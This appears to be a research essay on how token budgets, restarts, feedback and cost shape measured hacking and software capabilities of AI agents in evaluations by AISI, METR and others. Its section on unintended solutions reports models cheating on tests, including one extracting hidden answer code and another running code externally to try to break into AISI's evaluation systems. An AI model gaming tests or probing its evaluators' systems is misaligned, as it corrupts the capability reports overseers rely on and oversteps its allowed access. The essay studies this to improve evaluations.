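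The steeper trend, and with it the 60% figure, also can't hold all the way back to late 2024. The larger budget steepens the trend only because newer models gain more from it. If it multiplied every model's horizon by the same amount, the line would rise without changing slope. At the July frontier, the larger budget gives a horizon 7 times as long, which is 2.8 doublings. That gap grows by 0.6 doublings each time the small-budget horizon doubles, so it would have been zero about 4.7 doublings earlier, or 10 to 14 months at 67 to 91 days per doubling. Before then, the 50-million-token line would be below the 2.5-million-token line, which can't be right because every success within 2.5 million tokens also counts at 50 million.

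The 60% may depend heavily on the oldest models in the fit. Between the recent model in the table and the July frontier, the horizon grew 3-fold at 2.5 million tokens and 3.5-fold at 50 million, which is only 14% more doublings at the larger budget. All four horizons are rounded, and the recent model may not lie on AISI's trend line, so 14% is not an alternative estimate. But if it is roughly right, most of the extra slope comes from a few earlier models that gained little from a large budget.

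Token budgets also complicate comparisons with software horizons. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data since late 2024 and described this as close to its own estimate. METR says that its horizon study gave models enough tokens for their success rates to plateau, whereas AISI deliberately used a low cap. If the cap hid some of the recent progress on hacking tasks, the rates of progress in the two fields may have differed more than these estimates do.

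Human task time may be an uneven scale of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 of METR's tasks, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty for AI hardly changed across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

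AISI's hacking tasks may not have the same flat stretch, but if they do, it would affect the two trends differently. At 2.5 million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, which is in the middle of the stretch, and a larger budget could have moved it past the end. Some of the difference in doubling times would then come from where the models' horizons fall on the scale.

### Too few long tasks

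In May, two months before it published horizons at 50 million tokens, AISI warned that without the 2.5-million-token cap, models succeeded so often that horizons could not be calculated. A horizon lies between the tasks a model usually solves and those it usually fails, so it cannot be estimated when the model solves nearly everything. METR cites AISI's cap as an example of limiting token use to keep models' scores far enough apart to compare.

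AISI obtained its July horizons with a penalised logistic fit, which discourages extreme values when the data are too limited to determine the curve. The fit can produce a finite horizon even for a model that almost never fails, but that horizon then depends partly on the penalty. The longest task in the suite took 12 hours as of May, so the 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation unless AISI had added longer tasks by July.

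An error there would also change the estimated trend. At a doubling time of 79 days, the horizon at 2.5 million tokens doubles 4.6 times a year. At 50 million tokens the trend is 60% steeper, which means 7.4 doublings a year. If we assume for simplicity that the trend joins the first and last points, a true frontier horizon of 28 hours instead of 14 would make the large-budget trend about 80% steeper than the small-budget one, and a horizon of 7 hours would make it about 40% steeper. AISI's finding that the trend is steeper with a larger budget is therefore fairly safe, but the 60% figure is uncertain.

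The 80% horizon of 2 hours at the small budget is a little odd too, because Mythos Preview solved all of the longest tasks within that budget. The figure therefore can't mean that leading models usually failed on tasks longer than 2 hours. Failures on shorter tasks may have lowered the fitted curve, or AISI may have changed its tasks or method between May and July.

Only six tasks in the suite take 8 hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. A perfect score on six tasks is weak evidence, because a model that could solve only 61% of all similar tasks would still have about a 5% chance of solving six chosen at random. To rule out a true rate below 80% with the same confidence, a model would have to solve 14 out of 14. Giving the model more tokens or repeating the same six tasks wouldn't make up for the small number of tasks.

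Long tasks are slow to build, and models may solve them soon afterwards. Zero Energy took five months of work, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying "it was solved the first time we used it". AISI leaves its ranges out of the time-horizon estimates because it has so few. Even with a reliable measure of how long a human takes to complete it, Zero Energy would add only one task.

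Tokens are cheap compared with the work of building the ranges. Help Net Security reports a median cost of $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, so five runs on each of 14 such ranges would cost about $12,000. Building the 14 ranges one after another would take nearly six years.

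## Telling capability gains from extra search

A newer model may score higher than an older one at the same budget, a model may score higher with a larger budget, and one long run may beat several short ones that use the same total number of tokens. Evidence for one of these results is easily mistaken for evidence for another. AISI's tests of ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks show that newer models score higher and that every model gains from a larger budget, but not whether one run of 50 million tokens achieves more than five fresh runs of 10 million.

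Evaluators distinguish serial compute, the tokens spent on one long run, from parallel compute, the tokens divided among independent runs. An agent that builds on its earlier findings should gain more from serial compute than from parallel compute. If the agent mostly guesses, the two should help about equally.

### When search counts as skill

Extra attempts can raise a score even if the agent has learned nothing. An agent that can retry multiple-choice questions and is told whether each answer is right will eventually get them all right. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam for this reason.

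Hacking is different because an agent can't guess a flag from a short list, and it can usually see when an attack has worked. Wei and colleagues argue that attackers can therefore get results by using more computing power. On this view, search is part of the ability to hack, because an attacker who tries fifty ideas and recognises the one that works has succeeded. The profits of cybercrime may easily cover the cost of the other forty-nine.

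The argument is strongest when the attacker can return to the starting position after a failure. Someone analysing a copy of a program on their own computer can do this as often as they like. A live system may lock an account or block the attacker after a few failures, and Wei and colleagues allow only one attempt in such cases. An agent with a 20% chance of success per run has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten independent runs, but only a 20% chance if the first failure ends the attack. Evaluators normally reset the target before each run, so a pass@*k* score from a cyber range reflects the case that favours the attacker, where retries are possible.

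### Reach, reliability and efficiency

McFadyen and colleagues divide progress from older to newer models into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, a rule meant to exclude lucky one-off successes. Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within a model's reach, and efficiency is the number of output tokens a successful run needs on those tasks.

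The estimate for each part comes from a regression in which the oldest model's release date is 0 and the newest model's is 1. On a capture-the-flag task of average difficulty, the estimated change from o3 to Mythos Preview is a rise of 49 percentage points in reach and 22 points in reliability. Output tokens per solution fall to about a quarter of their earlier level, based on an efficiency coefficient of −0.599 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. The gain in reach is larger on harder tasks. The fitted gain is 72 points for a task that other models solve 30 points less often than average, and 26 points for one they solve 30 points more often than average.

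The efficiency figure compares models that solved different tasks. A newer model may use many tokens on hard tasks that older models never solved, which makes it look less efficient. When McFadyen and colleagues used only the 27 tasks that all ten models could reach, output tokens fell to about 40% of the oldest model's level, a smaller saving than in the full comparison. These tasks are among the easiest, so newer models may save more on harder ones. The equation for the full comparison also suggests larger savings on harder tasks, although in the appendix McFadyen and colleagues interpret a coefficient of that sign as meaning larger savings on easier tasks.

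These results compare models that all had 50 million tokens per run, so they do not show why a single model improves when its budget rises from 2 million to 50 million tokens. The larger budget might bring new tasks within reach or let the model solve the same tasks more often. To find out which, an evaluator has to calculate reach and reliability at each budget, which AISI said in July it had started to do.

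Reach also depends on reliability. Suppose an older model solves each task in a group 20% of the time and a newer model solves each one 50% of the time. The older model would pass the two-of-five test 26% of the time and the newer one 81%, a gap of 55 points in measured reach, even though the older model can solve every task. If the test instead required two successes in 20 runs, the older model would pass 93% of the time and the gap would nearly disappear.

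The two-run rule also inflates measured reliability, because a task passes only if its measured solve rate is at least 40%. Tasks with a true solve rate of 20% that pass have an average measured rate of 45%.

A token cap can also make better efficiency look like better reach. Suppose an older model has a constant chance of success per token and needs 200 million tokens on average, while a newer model needs 50 million and is otherwise identical. The table shows what an evaluator would measure with five runs per task and a cap of 50 million tokens.

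| Measurement | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one run succeeds | 22% | 63% |
| Chance of passing the two-of-five test | 31% | 94% |
| Median length of a successful run | 23M tokens | 19M tokens |

The newer model is four times as efficient, but its successful runs look only 19% shorter because the cap stopped the older model's slow runs before they could succeed. An evaluator would therefore credit nearly all the progress to reach and reliability. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that generational progress comes mainly from reach and reliability, but for the hacking suite this conclusion is weaker than it looks, because some of the apparent gain in reach could be a gain in efficiency that the cap hid.

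Although newer models do better on average, AISI reports that they do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite. Chance may account for part of this. If two models each had a 50% chance of solving a task on each run, the newer one would succeed in fewer of its five runs than the older one 38% of the time.

### One long run against ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues compared serial and parallel compute by reusing the runs from their controlled experiment. They cut off ten runs at a tenth of the full budget each and counted a task as solved if any of the ten had succeeded by then. The table compares this with the average result of one run at the full budget. The last column gives the total budget at which ten short runs start to do better than one long one.

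| Benchmark | Total budget | One long run | Ten short runs | Ten runs pull ahead at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10M | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5M | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 10M | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5M–10M |
| FrontierMath | 10M | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9M–10M |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30M | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23M–30M |

On the last three benchmarks, the agent works on a computer that keeps its changes between commands. Short runs there need far more tokens before restarting is worthwhile, presumably because each new run has to repeat the early work.

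FrontierMath results show most clearly that scores can rise with the token budget even when agents don't need long, continuous work. A single run solved about 51% of the problems within 1 million tokens and 62.5% within 10 million. Ten separate runs of 1 million tokens solved 65.3%, so, averaged over the six models, restarting reproduced the whole gain from the longer run.

The newest models are an exception. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 solved fewer FrontierMath problems with ten short runs than with one long one, and Opus 4.6 also did worse with short runs on TerminalBench. On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from restarts, partly because models that solve most tasks in one run have less room to improve. But that doesn't explain why restarts sometimes scored lower than the long run. These models probably used their earlier work during the long run. The evidence is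 thin, since the FrontierMath set has only 12 problems.

Both methods had the same token allowance, but they may not have used the same number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, 98% of the runs without feedback ended because the agent was repeating its answer, and only 2% used the full 5 million tokens. Ten runs of up to 500,000 tokens could together have used far more than the single run. Some of the 18.9-point gain may therefore come from using more tokens.

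The HealthBench gain is the least convincing. McFadyen and colleagues converted its continuous scores into passes and failures at the median, so about half of all single runs were bound to pass. The automatic grader was also noisy. Its errors, measured against two stronger graders, had a standard deviation of 0.24, while the pass mark was 0.38. Taking the best of ten runs favours answers that the grader scored too generously, so errors in both directions don't cancel out as they would in an average, although McFadyen and colleagues expect them to. Humanity's Last Exam doesn't have this problem, because the grader accepted only one wrong answer out of 2,186 in a check.

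McFadyen and colleagues left the hacking tasks out of this analysis, so it is unknown how much of the gain up to 50 million tokens could have come from restarts instead. AISI could get a first answer from its existing five runs per task for each model. Cutting them off at 10 million tokens would show how often five short runs succeed with the same total number of tokens as one long run.

Wei and colleagues tested repeated attempts on hacking tasks in a small experiment. Raising the number of attempts from one to ten improved scores, with diminishing returns. But their runs were too short to show much about agents that can work productively for tens of millions of tokens.

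### Where the best split lies

With very large budgets, a few fairly long runs may work best. *When Agents Slow Down* followed four agent systems on 14 open-ended problems in programming and machine learning, with up to 100 million tokens per session. Each submission received a score, so progress was visible throughout.

The study compares the agents with someone who simply makes more independent attempts and keeps the best. Suppose one side makes *n* attempts and the other makes *m* attempts of the same quality. The best attempt overall is equally likely to be any of the *n* + *m*, so the first side wins with probability *n*/(*n* + *m*), which means odds of *n* to *m*. On the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, this is an advantage of

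400 · log₁₀(*n*/*m*)

points. Ten times as many attempts therefore always adds 400 points, whatever the task.

Several of the agents at first gained faster than this, so continuing a session helped more than starting others, but all of them eventually gained more slowly. Kimi K2.7 fell below this rate at 38 million tokens on a shape-packing problem, which suggested splitting 100 million tokens among three sessions. The three sessions together rated 264 points above one long session and 355 above ten short ones, which implies that they would win about 82% and 89% of the time, respectively. The study suggests that agents commit early to an approach and then have trouble abandoning it, so a fresh session offers another chance of a good start.

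Hacking tasks may need longer runs than this, because an agent can get no credit until it has done a minimum amount of work. On the Zero Energy range, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 73.1 million tokens, so a single run with 100 million would succeed at least half the time. If one run in twelve finishes within 33 million tokens, at least one of three separate runs of that length would succeed only 23% of the time.

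Agents can also cooperate within each attempt. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a 27-billion-parameter model on 12 long tasks, including some in offensive security, with a budget of 100 agents. Ten teams of ten agents beat 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where one was tried. Cooperation raised the average quality of the work, and running separate teams gave more chances of an unusually good result.

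Restarts help only when runs of the same task can turn out differently. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian, who found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases. If the runs were independent, the predicted share would be about 60%. In those 83% of cases, a few more attempts would probably have changed nothing. METR's tasks are mostly software work, and the share might be lower for hacking.

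Extra attempts also help only if the successful one can be recognised. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that parallel attempts often didn't help because agents could not identify the right one. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) compared majority voting with reasoning before each step, on tasks that require many consecutive steps. With about the same number of tokens, voting improved results slightly and reasoning improved them substantially. A recovered flag identifies the successful attempt, but it doesn't help an agent carry out a long chain of steps.

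### Telling agents whether they are right

An agent can also search within one run by submitting several answers. The next table, with data from McFadyen and colleagues, shows how many points agents gained between their first submission and the end of the run.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
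| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Feedback significantly improved the final success rate only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. It may still have saved effort on TerminalBench, where agents needed up to 14 submissions without feedback, and five with it, to reach 90% of their gain.

Feedback on the exam gives agents information they would lack in real use, because no examiner can confirm each guess at an unanswered question. Such feedback is more realistic in hacking.

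AISI tested agents on hacking tasks only with feedback. Removing the feedback might make little difference on capture-the-flag tasks, because an agent that finds the flag will usually recognise it. It could make a larger difference on a task with no obvious end point, where an agent might stop too soon or keep working after it had succeeded.

### Solutions by unintended routes

A long run also gives an agent more time to find a flaw in the test. Suppose a task has a flaw that an agent finds once per 500 million tokens on average. It would find the flaw in 0.5% of runs with 2.5 million tokens and in 9.5% of runs with 50 million. Unless the evaluator reads the transcripts, those extra successes look like a normal benefit of a larger budget.

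METR (2026) encountered this problem on a large scale when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate depended heavily on how it scored runs that involved cheating.

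| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. A cheating run, like a cut-off run, doesn't show whether the agent could have solved the task as intended. Counting cheating runs as failures gives a cautious estimate of the model's ability, which may be too low. Excluding them removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

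Models also try to cheat in hacking evaluations. AISI analysed its own cyber tests and found that every model did so in some runs, with no clear trend as models became more capable. One model set off a security alert by running code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. AISI's figures count attempts, so they don't show how many scores cheating affected.

Cheating is harder to distinguish from skill in hacking than in software work, because finding overlooked weaknesses is part of the job. An agent that uses an unplanned weakness in the simulated target has done something a real attacker might do, even if the designers expected a harder route, whereas one that takes the answer from the scoring system has avoided the task. Zero Energy's configuration mistake is a third case, because it made the task easier without the agent having to attack the test. Evaluators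 could report each kind of success separately at each token budget to show which becomes more common as runs get longer.

### A test an evaluator could run

To test what a larger budget adds, an evaluator could run the same model on each task in two ways, with 50 million tokens for each method. The first method is a single run. The second divides the tokens among several fresh runs, such as three of about 17 million, five of 10 million or 25 of 2 million. The evaluator keeps the scaffold, tools and feedback the same and resets the target before each run. If a short run ends early, the agent starts another, so that both methods can use the full allowance.

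This test can distinguish agents with almost identical average budget curves, such as the two invented agents that go from 5% to about 30%. With 25 fresh runs of 2 million tokens, the agent that gains only from restarts would still score about 30%, while the one that needs a fixed amount of work for each task would score 5%. On a suite of 71 tasks, the first would solve about 21 and the second about four.

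From the same runs, the evaluator can count the tasks solved at least once at 2 million, 10 million and 50 million tokens, and measure the solve rate on each task. If the set of solved tasks stops growing while solve rates keep rising, the extra tokens are mainly improving reliability. Adding runs would make sense for tasks that the model has solved once or not at all.

The evaluator should then read the transcripts of late solves (successes that came after the short runs would have ended) and note which earlier findings each solution used and when the agent made them. If a solution depends on something the agent learned 20 million tokens earlier, the length of the run probably mattered. If it uses nothing from the earlier work, a fresh run might have found it just as easily.

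Run length is a poor substitute for this reading. *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that on a web-research benchmark, an agent succeeded on 97% of the tasks it finished within 20 actions but 14% of those that took 61 to 100. Hard tasks take longer and fail more often, so these figures don't show how a different limit would have affected success.

Studies of agents' records in other fields suggest what to look for. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi et al., 2026) found almost no correlation between run length and outcome across 85 runs. The best runs stood out by continuing to test new ideas in their second half. On a chip-design benchmark, fourth and later tries of the same idea made up 36% of the experiments but produced only 10% of the real gain. This suggests that productive late work often involves new ideas, though those ideas may still have depended on earlier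 results.

Experiments can directly test how an agent's later performance depends on its earlier work. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) reset the coding environment during long data-analysis tasks. Resetting helped agents that had been doing badly and hurt those that had been doing well, so earlier work can help or hinder an agent.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates how well an agent would do if it started again with its remaining budget. It checks these estimates against 240 real restarts, eight for each of 30 runs. Restarting whenever a language model judged that a run had gone wrong lowered expected success by 3 to 8 points, partly because the newest judges also restarted most of the successful runs they were shown.

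An evaluator of hacking agents could adapt this method by saving the complete state of unfinished runs at 10 million tokens. The evaluator would then continue several copies of each saved run and start an equal number of fresh runs, giving each the same number of additional tokens. If the continued copies succeed more often, the first 10 million tokens produced something useful. Equal success rates would mean the earlier work made no difference, and a lower rate for the copies would suggest the agent had become stuck. With eight copies and eight fresh runs on each of 30 tasks, a difference of about nine percentage points would be large enough to distinguish from chance.

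## How evaluators choose and report budgets

Readers can judge whether a low score reflects the model or its budget only if they know what limits the evaluator set. Most published results don't report these limits. McFadyen and colleagues surveyed 61 sources, including research papers, developers' announcements and leaderboards, that report scores on the seven benchmarks in their study. They counted how many sources omitted each detail of the test.

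| Detail of the test | Sources that omit it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit | 42 | 69% |
| Time limit | 47 | 77% |
| Turn limit | 57 | 93% |
| Cost limit | 57 | 93% |
| Number of runs per task | 34 | 56% |
| Number of answers allowed per run | 28 | 46% |

Some of these omissions are harmless, because an evaluator who caps tokens may have no turn limit to report. It is fairer to count the sources that mention no limit on tokens, turns, time or money. The survey includes 36 of these, or about 60% of its entries. The figure for time limits, 14 sources, overstates how many report a limit on the length of a run. Eight of the 14 give only a 30-second limit on each tool call, which wouldn't stop a run from going on for days.

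Reporting also varies by benchmark. For SWE-Bench Pro, 17 of 20 sources do not report a limit of any kind. For FrontierMath, 9 of 12 report a token limit, and 8 of those 9 come from Epoch AI, which runs its own tests and states the limits it used.

Only six of the survey's entries concern hacking tests, and all six come from AISI, so the survey doesn't show how AI developers report the budgets of their own hacking tests. Three of the six give a token limit. Those that don't include AISI's tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. McFadyen and colleagues cite Meta's safety report on its Muse Spark model as evidence that extra compute helps on such tasks, so at least one developer seems to have examined the effect of compute. AISI wrote in March 2026 that some organisations report their limits but that the practice is inconsistent. In July, it said leading providers were now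 supporting better reporting, but didn't name them.

AISI asks evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. They should also publish how many failed runs ended at a limit, because only those could have succeeded with a larger budget. For example, two models might each solve 40 of 100 tasks with one run per task. If three of the first model's failed runs ended at a limit, a larger budget could have raised its score to 43% at most, whereas a second model with 54 such runs could have reached 94%.

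Evaluators should also distinguish a limit from the most that any run used. The survey lists $60 as the cost limit in AISI's March experiment, but AISI reports that its runs cost no more than that. The limit that ended runs was 50 million tokens.

### Cost per success

An evaluator who sets the budget too low will underestimate the model, and one who sets it too high will pay for tokens that don't improve the result. To help evaluators choose a budget, Irregular has proposed measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. If runs are independent, this is also the average amount an attacker would spend starting new runs until one succeeded.

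The table shows an invented example with ten runs at each of three budgets.

| Budget | Average cost per run | Cost of ten runs | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $2 | $20 | 1 | $20 |
| Medium | $8 | $80 | 5 | $16 |
| Large | $14 | $140 | 6 | about $23 |

The medium budget has the lowest cost per success, but the agent succeeds more often with the large one. Raising the budget to medium adds $60 to the cost of the ten runs and brings four more successes, at $15 each. Raising it again to large adds another $60 but brings only one more success. That extra success may still matter most to a safety evaluator, especially if it comes from a task that the agent never solves with a smaller budget.

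AISI suggests that evaluators can maximise the capability estimate without overspending by finding the budget with the lowest cost per success. In the example, testing at that budget would underestimate the most a model can do, though it is a good guide to what an attacker might choose to spend per run.

Ten runs are also too few to show which budget has the lowest cost per success. The 95% interval for the success rate corresponds to $10 to $43 per success for the medium budget and $16 to $53 for the large one, so the large budget could easily be the cheaper of the two.

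AISI and Irregular predicted that cost per success would fall and then rise as the budget grew, and both found this pattern on their difficult tasks. Larger budgets don't always produce it. If an agent has a constant chance of success with each token and needs *τ* tokens on average, a run with budget *B* uses τ(1 − exp(−*B*/*τ*)) tokens on average and succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−*B*/*τ*). The average number of tokens used per success is therefore *τ*, whatever the budget. Large budgets waste no tokens in this case because a run stops as soon as it succeeds.

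The initial fall appears if the agent must do some preparatory work before it has any chance of success, since a budget that covers only the preparation buys nothing. The later rise comes from runs that can't succeed, because they use up any budget they receive. AISI mentions runs in which the model has made a fatal error, followed a fruitless path or met a problem it cannot solve. If every run needs *s* tokens of preparation and a share *f* of runs is hopeless, the average number of tokens per success, for budgets above *s*, is

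*C*(*B*) = *τ* + [*s* + *f*(*B* − *s*)] / [(1 − *f*)(1 − exp(−(*B* − *s*)/*τ*))].

Take 5 million tokens of preparation, an average of 10 million more to succeed, and 30% hopeless runs.

| Budget per run | 10M | 20M | 50M | 100M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 28% | 54% | 69% | 70% |
| Tokens per success | 34M | 27M | 37M | 58M |

The agent uses the fewest tokens per success with a budget of about 19 million tokens, at which it succeeds in 53% of runs, well below the 70% it can reach. If the evaluator adds impossible tasks until 60% of runs cannot succeed, the most efficient budget for the same agent falls to about 16 million. A budget taken from another evaluator's results therefore depends on that evaluator's choice of tasks.

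### The price of a full evaluation

Individual runs are fairly cheap. AISI's averaged about $10 in the March experiment, and Irregular's averaged $20 or less, except on a few of its hardest tasks.

The expense comes from the number of runs. At $10 per run, running each of 71 tasks five times costs $3,550 per model, or $35,500 for ten models. Ten runs per task would double these costs. The controlled part of the study by McFadyen and colleagues ran each combination of 398 tasks, six models and two kinds of feedback five times, for a total of 23,880 runs.

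Larger budgets also buy less improvement per dollar, because AISI's scores rise by about the same amount with each doubling. Suppose each doubling of the token budget adds five points and doubles the cost. If $3,550 gives a score of 40%, then reaching 45% costs $7,100 and reaching 55% costs $28,400. Actual costs would rise somewhat less because successful runs stop early. An evaluator can save more by storing the state of every run that reaches the limit and later continuing only those runs.

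Adjusting the number of runs for each task can also save money. AISI has released optstop, a tool that keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough. This makes sense for repeated runs at one budget, but a stable score at a small budget isn't a reason to avoid testing a larger one. An agent that fails all ten runs at 10 million tokens has a very stable score, yet it may succeed with more tokens.

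Evaluators can find it harder to get more time than more tokens. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that computing costs are rising sharply and that some testers now get far less time to study models. An evaluator can run many attempts in parallel, but spending more doesn't necessarily make any single attempt finish sooner. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so a tester with two days before a release would have to start every run almost immediately and would have no time to repeat a faulty one.

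### Matching the budget to the purpose

McFadyen and colleagues recommend studying performance at both low and high token budgets. The results indicate what poorly funded and well-funded attackers could do, respectively. They also want evaluators to justify other choices, such as feedback and parallel runs, based on the kind of attacker or deployment they have in mind.

At current prices, however, even attackers with little money can afford AISI's larger budgets. AISI reported a price of about $85 per 100 million tokens for the Claude Opus models, so an attacker with $1 million could buy over a trillion tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer of the two models that solved Zero Energy, took a median of 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens on it. At that pace, a single continuous run would take about 24 years to use a trillion tokens. The attacker would have to divide the money among thousands of simultaneous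 runs, so an evaluator who wants to represent a rich attacker needs to test parallel runs as well as longer ones. A score from a single run of 100 million tokens is a lower bound on what such an attacker could achieve.

The choice of budget also depends on how many successes the attacker wants. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) argues that if a model needs heavy computing during use to perform well, someone who steals it still has to pay for that computing, which makes the theft less valuable for running the model at scale. But someone who needs high performance on only a few tasks, such as getting information about chemical or biological weapons, can concentrate the money there, so more models become good enough to be dangerous. By the same reasoning, a criminal who attacks many small companies would care about cost per success, while a government after one valuable target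 might accept a very high cost. An evaluation of the government threat should therefore use a budget well above the one with the lowest cost per success.

Cerruti warns in *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* that a model may seem safe in a limited evaluation and become unsafe when an adversary applies more compute. Adversaries can also use compute to try many versions of a prompt or to improve their attacks with other models. A token budget for a hacking task with safeguards switched off leaves out this additional compute. Evaluators would need a separate budget curve showing how well the safeguards hold up as it increases.

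To compare models over time, McFadyen and colleagues advise evaluators to test every model under the same rules and over the same wide range of budgets, because a single low budget can hide what newer models gain from a high one. If an evaluator stopped an old model at 10 million tokens and ran a new one to 100 million, their results can be compared only up to 10 million. The evaluator may not be able to run the old model further if its developer has withdrawn it, which is a reason to test each new model with a larger budget than seems necessary at the time.

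Giving models equal token budgets doesn't equalize spending, because token prices differ greatly between models. Equal token budgets are a reasonable basis for tracking ability, but equal spending is more relevant for estimating which model a criminal would choose. Readers can make either comparison when evaluators publish both token use and prices.

### Safety thresholds and falling prices

A safety rule based on a score needs to specify the token budget too. For example, a developer might promise stronger safeguards for any model that solves at least 20% of a set of hard hacking tasks. If the score of AISI's hypothetical model rises by the same amount with each doubling of the budget, from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, it passes 20% at about 14 million. An evaluator who stops at 10 million tokens records 17.5%, so the developer could release the model without the stronger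 safeguards and still keep its promise, even though anyone could push the model past the threshold by spending a few more dollars.

If a model clearly scores above the 20% threshold at some budget, it has the capability, and testing it with a larger budget won't change that. A score below 20% is weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability, because it might pass with a larger budget. Evaluators can therefore save money by starting with a small budget and stopping if the model crosses the threshold. If it doesn't, they should raise the budget before declaring the model safe, especially if its score is still rising with budget.

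Some laws set thresholds based on the computing used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, places extra requirements on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Ord argues that such thresholds become less useful when performance depends more on computing during use. He cites an estimate from Epoch AI that ten times more computing during use can help as much as three to ten times more in training. With that tenfold increase, a model trained with half the threshold amount could perform like one trained with 1.5 to 5 times the threshold. The estimate dates from 2023 and concerns tasks in general, so it is only a rough guide to hacking. Ord also notes that the gains often level off after computing during use has grown by a few factors of ten.

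Any choice of budget goes out of date as token prices fall. AISI points out that capabilities too expensive for most people today may become affordable. If the price halves every year, an attacker who can buy 50 million tokens today could buy 400 million for the same money in three years. AISI's hypothetical model would then go from 30% to about 46% if its gains continued at the same rate.

A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can retest or withdraw it as prices fall, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Before releasing an open-weight model, a developer should consider what attackers will be able to afford over the model's useful life, which may mean testing with budgets that few attackers would pay for now.

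### Minimum informative budgets

AISI is trying to define what it calls "minimum informative budgets". According to its July post, it checks whether the set of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing as the budget increases. This is a better guide than the average score, which can keep rising because the model solves the same tasks more often. All ten models on AISI's hacking suite were still improving at 50 million tokens, but this alone doesn't show that they were still solving new tasks.

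With only a few runs per task, the number of tasks a model can solve can appear to stop growing at too small a budget. Suppose a larger budget gives a model a 10% chance per run on each of ten tasks that it could not solve with a smaller one. If the evaluator counts a task as solvable only after two successes in five runs, each of the ten has about an 8% chance of counting. There is a 43% chance that none will count, in which case the evaluator would conclude that the smaller budget was enough. Requiring only one success would catch more of these tasks but might include a few flukes.

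Reach can also stop growing because the model has solved every task in the suite. The budget is then large enough for those tasks, but it may be far too small for harder ones. Evaluators also need to find the minimum budget again for each new model, because it may make good use of tokens that the previous model wasted. An evaluator who reuses the old minimum will be least accurate about the models that have improved most.

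An evaluator could raise the budget in large steps, perhaps threefold each time, and stop only when a whole step leads to no newly solved tasks. Publishing the results of that last step would show readers why the evaluator stopped. The resulting minimum budget would apply only to the model, scaffold and tasks tested, but it would still be more informative than an arbitrary limit.

### Forecasting from cheaper runs

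If evaluators could predict results at high token budgets from results at low ones, they could avoid many of the largest runs. AISI is developing methods for this but lists it as an open question. Prediction is difficult because several reasonable curves can fit the same low-budget results. In the next table, an invented model scores 10% with 1 million tokens and 25% with 10 million, and the other scores are forecasts.

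| Assumption about each tenfold increase | 1M | 10M | 100M | 1B | 10B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score rises by 15 points | 10% | 25% | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| The odds of success triple | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Each gain is half the previous one | 10% | 25% | 33% | 36% | 38% |

The first line reaches 100% at 1 trillion tokens, so it has to bend by then, and perhaps much earlier. The second forecast shows that a straight line can also be too low. With a safety threshold of 45%, the three forecasts for 100 million tokens would lead to different decisions.

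Evaluators can test forecasting methods on runs they already have. AISI could hide everything that happened after 10 million tokens in its capture-the-flag runs, forecast the scores at 50 million, and compare the forecasts with the actual results. Ideally, evaluators would develop the method on older models and test it on newer ones, since they will need it for models they haven't seen. Passing this test would show only that the method works for a fivefold increase in budget, and predicting the effect of a hundredfold increase would mean extrapolating much further.

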